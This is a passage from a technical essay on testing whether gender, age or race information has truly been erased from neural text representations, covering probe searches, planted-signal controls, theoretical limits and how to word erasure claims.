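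Some evidence also suggests that the leakage is not purely accidental. If it were an accident involving particular authors, it should disappear when the test authors are new, but the probes still scored 53.7% and 53.5%. This evidence is weaker than 10,000 tweets would suggest, because the original collection covered only 436 users. If everyone tweeted equally often, the test tweets would come from about 26 people. The 55.1% for age on blogs is hard to interpret for the same reason. It looks like clear leakage if all 8,000 test sentences are independent, but it may reflect the style of a few bloggers.

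Barrett and colleagues also tested their probes with shuffled attribute labels, and the probes scored between 49.5% and 50.3%. They take this as a sign that their models are not too expressive. However, they appear to have shuffled the labels only in the test data, and any classifier scores about 50% on shuffled test labels. To test for memorising, they needed to shuffle the training labels too.

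They describe their results as "orthogonal" to Elazar and Goldberg's main finding, that adversarial training does not always remove an attribute. That seems right, because new probes could still predict gender and age for tweets in the same collection. Any claim of complete erasure that covered those tweets was false, even if the remaining information was of little use elsewhere.

### Can any representation pass?

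If researchers keep strengthening the probe, eventually no useful representation may be able to pass the erasure test. An injective function never gives two different inputs the same output, so someone with unlimited knowledge and computing power can always recover the input from the output. Pimentel and colleagues argue that BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors. If so, its vectors contain exactly as much information about any property as the sentences themselves.

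*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves a similar result for decoder-only transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots. With standard initialisation and training, different prompts almost surely produce different internal states, and even the state at the last word identifies the whole prompt. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that this applies only to states that real inputs produce, because individual parts of a transformer map different vectors to the same output.

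Erasure doesn't necessarily change this. Deleting a few of BERT's 768 dimensions rarely gives two real biographies the same vector, so an unlimited probe could still identify the biography behind each vector and predict gender as well as the original text allows.

We can learn little about real probes from this kind of success, as a small example shows. Suppose a million people are represented by different six-digit numbers, from 000000 to 999999, with even numbers for women and odd numbers for men. One encoder reverses the digits, so 123456 becomes 654321. Another replaces each number using a randomly shuffled list of all million numbers. Both changes are reversible, so neither removes any information about gender.

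| Representation | Unlimited probe | Best rule that reads one digit | Lookup table of 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 100% | 100% | 50.5% |
| Digits reversed | 100% | 100% | 50.5% |
| Numbers shuffled at random | 100% | about 50.2% | 50.5% |

The reversed numbers are easy to read because the first digit now gives the person's gender. After the random shuffle, a probe needs the list or a label for almost everyone. A lookup table built from 10,000 labelled people covers only 1% of the population, and its answers for the rest are guesses. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models. The internal states have only one correct inverse, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

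So if the text reveals something about the attribute, and the encoder and the erasure step are both injective, we can reject a claim that the attribute and the representation are independent without an experiment. The stricter standard can be met in principle, for example by a vector that is the same for everyone. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies how much other information can remain after perfect erasure, and gives a function that guarantees perfect erasure. But the guarantee assumes that the vectors take finitely many values and that their distribution is known, and the paper notes that this distribution can be hard to estimate from little data.

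### What a limited probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a probe family V. Let H_V(Z | X) be the lowest expected log loss that any probe in V can reach when it sees the vector, and H_V(Z) the lowest it can reach without seeing it. The usable information is

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X).

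Every family must include probes that ignore the vector, so the result is never negative. It is zero if X and Z are independent, and it equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function.

In the number example, let V contain the rules that read one digit. The usable information is one bit for the original numbers, one bit after reversing the digits, and about 0.00001 bits after the random shuffle. The mutual information is one bit in all three cases.

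Processing the vectors can increase usable information, but not mutual information. Decrypting a message, for example, makes its contents easier to predict. This doesn't contradict Pimentel and colleagues because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing only makes existing information more usable. Rescaling and de-censoring helped earlier probes in this way.

With this definition, complete erasure can mean that the usable information is zero for a stated family of predictors. *LEACE* makes this kind of claim for linear predictors, and that claim can be true even though the original text remains recoverable in principle.

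Xu and colleagues tested how far such erasure carries over to other families. They trained encoders to hide attributes from one family and then attacked them with others, using the Adult and German datasets and a set of health records. The families were a smoothed form of nearest neighbours, a two-layer network and a three-layer network. Usually, the family the encoder was trained against recovered the least. In one case, an encoder hid the attribute from the nearest-neighbour family, but the two-layer network reached an AUROC of 0.857, where guessing scores 0.5.

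Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on how far an estimate of usable information from n examples can be from the true value. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error is at most

4R + 2B√(2 log(1/δ) / n),

where R measures how well the family can fit random noise and B limits how extreme the log probabilities can be. Unlike the accuracy of one failed probe, this gives an upper limit on leakage within the family. The limit is loose, though. Take B = 3, so that no probe gives any class a probability below about 5%, and leave out R. With 95% confidence and 10,000 examples, the possible error is 0.16, while the log loss from guessing between two equal classes is only 0.69. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 2.7 million examples, and an information value of 0.01 still allows a probe to be right 57% of the time.

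The theorem also assumes that training finds the member of the family that best fits the sample. This assumption is realistic for logistic regression but usually impossible to verify for a neural network.

### When the model ignores the attribute

A probe can recover an attribute that the main classifier ignores. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) raise this point in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* against Elazar and Goldberg, who had treated it as a failure of adversarial training when a probe recovered an attribute.

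Kumar and colleagues propose measuring use instead. Suppose most positive tweets in a dataset come from women and most negative ones from men. A classifier that relies on gender will do badly on the minority groups, positive tweets by men and negative tweets by women. Their spuriousness score is

|1 − (minority accuracy of the classifier / minority accuracy of a clean classifier)|.

The clean classifier is trained on people of one gender only, so gender can't improve its predictions. If the clean classifier scores 80% on the minority groups and the ordinary classifier scores 60%, the spuriousness score is 0.25.

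By this measure, adversarial training still failed. Kumar and colleagues followed Elazar and Goldberg's training procedure and chose the adversary strength that removed the concept best. On a dataset of sentence pairs, where the concept was whether words like "no" and "never" were present, adversarial training lowered the score but left it well above zero. On tweets, with gender or race as the concept, it did not significantly reduce the score. On artificial sentences, the score was zero after ordinary training and higher after adversarial training, so trying to remove the concept had made the classifier start using it.

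A probe can therefore recover an attribute that a classifier doesn't use, but in these experiments the classifiers did use it. The score is an indirect measure. On the artificial sentences, the researchers could also run a direct test by changing the concept and watching the prediction, and the score's correlation with this test was 0.83.

Kumar and colleagues also show that a probe may rely on the wrong features. For example, four biographies might each have a profession coordinate followed by a gender coordinate, with the women at (1, 1) and (−1, 3) and the men at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The sign of the gender coordinate identifies gender perfectly. A boundary based on that coordinate alone passes one unit from the nearest biographies, while a boundary based on the sum of both coordinates passes 1.41 units from all four. A classifier that maximizes the margin will therefore use the sum, although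 it is no more accurate.

If INLP then deletes the sum, the difference between the coordinates still separates one of the women from one of the men. A second round deletes the difference too, leaving no information about profession. Kumar and colleagues saw similar damage in experiments with classifiers that had never used the concept. On the sentence pairs, INLP eventually reduced these classifiers to guessing whenever the concept and the main task were correlated. A fall in main-task accuracy after erasure is therefore not good evidence that the model had been using the concept.

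A probe can also succeed by using a feature that is correlated with the erased concept. If 80% of the nurses in a dataset are women and 80% of the surgeons are men, a probe can predict gender with 80% accuracy from a vector that encodes only profession. The vector does leak information about gender, but only through profession.

A control task can separate this leak from other information in the vector. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting a model's internal state would succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The paper therefore also trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the control probes' by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. An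 evaluator of erasure could similarly shuffle gender labels within each profession. The control probe could then learn only what profession reveals about gender, and any additional accuracy from the real probe would have to come from something else in the vector.

Whether it matters that an attribute can be recovered depends on who receives the vectors. If a company uses them only inside one fixed classifier, only that classifier's decisions affect people, and Kumar and colleagues recommend focusing on predictions in such cases. But if a voice assistant sends vectors to a server, anyone with access to them there can train a probe on them. A new classifier may also use an attribute that the old one ignored.

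## What should an evaluation show before it claims complete erasure?

Before claiming that no probe could recover an attribute, an evaluator has to search for it thoroughly and show that the search would have found a faint signal if there had been one.

### The search

These steps are in the order in which an evaluator would take them.

1. Set aside labelled examples that the eraser has never seen. An eraser can remove an attribute from its own training examples and leave it in new ones. Suppose an evaluator fits LEACE to 10,000 examples from the earlier model, with 768 independent coordinates and class averages a distance of 2 apart. LEACE makes the averages of those examples equal, so logistic regression trained on the same examples learns nothing. But because of sampling noise, LEACE deletes a slightly wrong direction, and on new examples the best linear probe would still be right about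 60.5% of the time. If the evaluator had fitted LEACE to 295,079 examples, that would fall to about 52.0%.

2. Rescale the features. This catches signals stored in very small numbers, like the one Gupta and colleagues uncovered. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation may not be enough. Suppose one coordinate is a + 0.001z and another is a − 0.001z, where a is ordinary variation and z = ±1 is the attribute. Both coordinates vary by a normal amount, and only the tiny difference between them reveals z. Whitening, which gives every direction the same variance, would enlarge that difference. It also enlarges noise when there are few examples, so it makes sense to try both kinds of rescaling.

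3. Run the probe on the unerased vectors, which is the ordinary positive control. If the probe can't find the attribute there, something basic is wrong, such as labels that don't match their vectors. It also helps to shuffle all the labels before splitting the data. If the probe still beats chance, the test set probably contains training examples.

4. Sweep the penalty until both underfitting and overfitting appear. At the strong end, the probe should do badly even on its training data. At the weak end, it should do clearly better on its training data than on new data. This catches a range that ends too soon, as when C had to exceed about 120. A linear probe with plenty of data may never overfit, in which case the sweep should end with no penalty at all.

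5. Train past the plateau. Some probes learn almost nothing for hundreds of passes and then learn the whole signal. An evaluator can save the weights regularly, continue for several times as long as seems necessary, and use the saved weights with the lowest validation loss. The extra training then costs time but can't make the validation loss of the chosen weights any worse.

6. Use several probe families, with restarts. A signal can suit one family and defeat another, as Akbari and colleagues found. The evaluator should also search within subgroups. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) fits a separate linear probe within each class of the main task, and finds that low linear leakage over the whole dataset does not generally mean low leakage within a class.

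7. Choose the probe on validation data and score it once on test data. Otherwise the winner may just have been lucky. The same applies to the eraser. If researchers train several versions and keep the one with the lowest leakage, they need to measure it again on data that played no part in the choice.

8. Report the largest leakage found, together with the search budget. The result to report is the test accuracy of the chosen probe, not an average over all the probes. The budget includes the probe families, the number of settings and restarts, the length of training and the number of examples. Without it, readers can't tell whether the evaluator tried three probes or three hundred.

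An evaluation should also state which cases its leakage figure covers. *MANCE* (2026) limits how much an eraser may damage other concepts and compares methods within that limit. It warns that low average leakage is weaker evidence when the average covers only a few of the experimental settings. If coverage isn't reported, a method could look good because the average leaves out the cases in which it failed.

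### Why the ordinary positive control is too easy

Under the sample-size formula given earlier, a probe can have enough data to pass the ordinary control but far too little to detect the weaker signal that remains after erasure.

Simai and colleagues tested whether vectors for tweets from DIAL-MENTION were independent of race labels. They measured HSIC between the vectors and the labels, compared it with the values after 500 random shuffles of the labels, and repeated this on 20 separate samples of each size. For unerased BERT vectors, the test rejected independence in all 20 samples of 1,000 tweets. For their erased vectors, the number of rejections rose with sample size, from none with 1,000 tweets to four with 2,000 and 13 with 5,000.

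At the test's 5% level, chance alone would produce about one rejection in 20. Thirteen is far more than that, so the erased vectors still depended on race. Someone who used only 1,000 tweets would have had a perfect positive control and still missed that dependence.

### Planting a faint signal

A better control uses a signal about as faint as the leakage that the evaluator wants to rule out. One way to make such a signal is to shift some of the erased vectors:

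1. Whiten the vectors, and give each one a random label, A or B. The labels have nothing to do with the vectors, so no probe can beat 50%.
2. Pick a random direction. Move every A vector a distance Δ/2 one way along it, and every B vector the same distance the other way.
3. Run the whole search on the shifted vectors, including the tuning.
4. Repeat with new labels and directions, and count how often the search finds the signal.

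For normally distributed vectors, the best classifier is right with probability Φ(Δ/2). Setting this to 55% gives Δ = 0.251, about a quarter of a standard deviation. By the earlier sample-size formula, a mean-difference probe trained on 10,000 vectors with 768 coordinates would score

Φ(0.0632 / (2√(0.0632 + 0.3072))) = 52.1%,

where 0.0632 is Δ² and 0.3072 is the contribution of sampling noise. With 100,000 training examples, the noise term falls to 0.0307 and the score rises to 54.1%.

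So a score of 52% from the smaller probe can't rule out leakage of 55%. The formula also works in reverse to show how much leakage a measured score could represent.

| Probe's measured accuracy | Best possible accuracy if it trained on 1,000 examples | If it trained on 10,000 | If it trained on 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 55.9% | 53.4% | 52.0% |
| 52% | 58.4% | 54.9% | 53.0% |
| 53% | 60.3% | 56.1% | 54.0% |

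The table ignores noise in the test set and assumes that the signal is a simple shift. If the signal is nonlinear, accuracy could be much higher than the table shows.

A planted signal tests whether an evaluator can detect a leak and measure its size. If the probe trained on 10,000 examples is tested on 98,344, a score of 52.1% is clearly above chance, so the evaluator would detect the leak but report less than half of it. With only 2,000 test examples, the evaluator would miss the leak about four times in ten at the usual 5% significance level.

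A shift is the easiest kind of faint signal to find, because a linear probe can use it. To plant other kinds, the evaluator can leave the vectors unchanged and make up the labels. For example, the evaluator could label each vector A if the product of two of its coordinates is positive and B if it is negative, then flip each label with a probability of 45%. For any vector, the rule matches the final label with a probability of exactly 55%, so no probe can do better on average. Unlike the shift, this method works for vectors with any distribution.

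Such a signal can be extremely hard to find. Suppose a probe calculates all 295,296 squares and pairwise products of the 768 coordinates and applies the mean-difference rule to them. With 100,000 examples, the same formula predicts an accuracy of about 50.1%. This rough estimate shows that a search that is good at detecting a linear leak of 55% can be nearly useless for detecting a nonlinear leak of the same size.

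The evaluator should therefore plant several kinds of signal, such as a shift, a product of features, a rule that uses a direction with very little variance, and a signal that appears in only one profession. Even if the search finds all of them, it could still miss other kinds. A brief look through preprints turned up no published erasure evaluation that plants signals of known size, so it is hard to say how well existing evaluations would detect them.

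### Comparing the averages

For linear probes, a proof can replace the search. *LEACE* proves that if every class has the same average vector, a linear predictor can't do better under a convex loss than one that always gives the same prediction. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss of the predictions for each class is at least as high as the loss of their average, and a linear predictor's average prediction depends only on the average vector.

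The theorem covers every linear predictor, however it is trained, but only for convex losses, so it doesn't rule out above-chance accuracy, as the example with four clusters showed. It also applies to the averages of the whole population, while LEACE equalises the averages of a sample, so the fit to 10,000 examples in the first step of the search left a linear signal in new data.

Comparing the averages on new data can be more sensitive than training a probe. With 10,000 new examples from the same model, the squared distance between the two sample averages is about 0.307 if the true averages are equal, with a standard deviation of 0.016. The planted shift raises the expected value to 0.370. A test at the 5% level would detect this about 98% of the time, compared with about 58% for the probe that trains on 10,000 examples and has 2,000 test examples. Subtracting the 0.307 expected from noise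 also gives a fair estimate of the leak's size, here 0.063, which corresponds to a best possible accuracy of 55%.

These figures apply when the evaluator knows how the coordinates vary and can rescale them correctly. Shuffling the labels many times gives a test that doesn't need the theoretical values.

### A limit from density estimates

*LEACE* conjectures that protecting an attribute from nonlinear probes in general, without damaging the vectors, requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

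Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, replace that knowledge with an estimate. They estimate a probability density for each group, which describes how common each combination of features is in that group. Their method, FNF, then trains two encoders, one per group, to make the encoded groups look alike. Both encoders are normalizing flows, neural networks that can also run exactly in reverse. This makes it possible to calculate a group's density at any encoded vector z:

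density at z = p(x) · |det(∂x/∂z)|,

where x is the input that this group's encoder turns into z, and p(x) is the group's density at x. The determinant corrects for how much the encoder stretches or squeezes the space.

Nobody then has to train the best possible probe, because it simply picks the group with the higher density at z. Let D be the share of group 1 that this probe assigns to group 1, minus the share of group 0 that it also assigns to group 1. If the groups are equally common, its accuracy is

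(1 + D) / 2,

and no other probe can do better. The paper shows how to estimate D from samples. By its formula, about 87,000 samples from each group are enough to be 95% confident that D is at most 0.01 above the estimate.

An invertible encoder normally keeps all the information in its input, including the attribute. FNF avoids this by using a separate encoder for each group, so each vector could have come from either of two inputs, one in each group. The drawback is that a user has to know a person's group before encoding that person's data.

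On the Adult data, Balunović and colleagues compared FNF with three adversarial methods. They first attacked each adversarial method with the kind of network it had trained against, and then with a stronger attack. The stronger attack used a larger network, with three layers of 200 units, for LAFTR and the preprocessing that Gupta and colleagues had proposed for the other two.

| Method | Main-task accuracy | Attribute accuracy, original kind of adversary | Attribute accuracy, stronger attack | Limit for any probe |
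|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 85.99% | 66.68% | 74.50% | None |
| Roy and Boddeti's entropy training | 85.90% | 50.00% | 85.18% | None |
| LAFTR | 86.09% | 72.05% | 84.58% | None |
| FNF | 84.43% | Not applicable | 59.56% | 61.12% |

The second row is an example of a false claim of erasure. A test with the original kind of adversary would have found nothing, although a different attack recovered the attribute with 85% accuracy. FNF leaks much less and has a limit, but it lowers main-task accuracy by about 1.5 points. A limit of 61.12% is still not complete erasure, and the 59.56% shows that some of the attribute remains.

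The limit also depends on the density estimates, and Balunović and colleagues prove how much errors in them could raise it. If each group's estimated probability of any event is off by up to 0.05, D can be up to 0.1 higher, which would raise the limit from 61% to about 66%. They say the exact size of these errors is often impossible to calculate. Instead, they trained networks with two hidden layers of 50 units on the encoded data and found that their accuracy stayed below the limits.

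This check has the same weakness as any other failed probe, since a weak network would stay below the limit even if the limit were wrong. The networks got close to the limits, which suggests they were not very weak, but a stronger probe might have exceeded those limits.

### A limit from counting

Density estimates are reliable only under restrictive assumptions, such as smoothness, as Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, point out. Their own method avoids densities by allowing the encoder only a small number of possible outputs. The encoder is a decision tree that sorts people into cells and gives everyone in a cell the same vector. A probe can't tell the people in a cell apart, so the best it can do is give them all the same answer. This means that an evaluator can work out the best probe's accuracy by counting:

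1. In each cell, count the members of each group among people who played no part in building the tree. Use the counts to calculate an upper confidence limit on how well a probe can do in that cell.
2. Average these limits over another sample, so that cells with more people count for more, and add a margin for sampling error.

The result, S, is an upper limit on any probe's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on the two groups. The limit holds with 95% confidence whatever the shape of the data, as long as the people in the samples are drawn independently from the population that the claim covers.

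Jovanović and colleagues report the limit as 2S − 1, which is also the largest possible gap between the shares of the two groups that receive a positive decision. In one example with health records and age as the attribute, a network's decisions had a gap of 26.2 percentage points, and the limit was 39.1. The researchers then trained 24 other classifiers on the same vectors, half of them to make the gap as large as possible. Some had a larger gap than the first network, but all stayed below the limit.

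These gaps convert directly into measures of leakage. A classifier with a gap of 26.2 points has a balanced accuracy of 63.1% when used as a probe for age. A limit of 39.1 points on the gap means that no probe can exceed about 69.6%, so the best probe's balanced accuracy is between these two figures.

The limit can be loose, though. When the researchers reused encoders for new tasks, one limit was 0.73 even though the measured gap was at most 0.20. That limit would allow a balanced accuracy of 86.5%.

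More cells preserve more information but make the limit looser, because each cell has fewer people. Suppose the two groups are equally common and an evaluator counts 10,000 people in ten cells of 1,000, with exactly 500 from each group in every cell. The limit is still about 54.5%. With 100 cells of 100 people, also split evenly, it is about 67%. No finite sample could bring the limit down to exactly 50%.

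The method also can't certify ordinary BERT vectors, because almost every biography has a different vector and would be alone in its cell. An evaluator would first have to group the vectors and publish only the group numbers, which discards a lot of detail. Jovanović and colleagues tried a simple version with k-means clustering, but they expect poor results from encoders that ignore the attribute.

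### How to word the result

The numbers in the following examples are invented. When a probe succeeds, the evaluator can make a firm claim that some of the attribute remains, but not that the probe has found all of it:

A support vector machine predicted gender with 57.3% accuracy on 50,000 new biographies (95% interval 56.9% to 57.7%), compared with 50% for guessing. The vectors therefore still contain information about gender, and a stronger probe might recover more.

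When every probe fails, the claim should include the search budget and the results with planted signals, even the bad ones:

> We found no gender leakage using 240 settings from four probe families, with three restarts per setting and 100,000 training biographies. The probe we chose on validation data scored 50.2% on 50,000 test biographies (95% interval 49.8% to 50.6%), where guessing scores 50%. We also tested the same search on planted signals that allowed at most 55% accuracy. It found a linear signal in 19 of 20 trials, but a product of two features in only one of 20. We therefore can't rule out nonlinear leakage of that size.

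When there is a proof, the claim should name the probe family and the data that the proof covers. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* is careful in this way. It limits its main claims to linear leakage and says that they are not "guarantees of complete concept removal". For LEACE, the wording could be:

> After erasure, men and women have the same average vector in the 295,079 biographies used to fit LEACE. On those biographies, no linear predictor can achieve a lower convex loss than a constant prediction. On 50,000 new biographies, a test at the 5% level found no difference between the averages. We make no claim about classification accuracy, nonlinear probes or leakage within a single profession.
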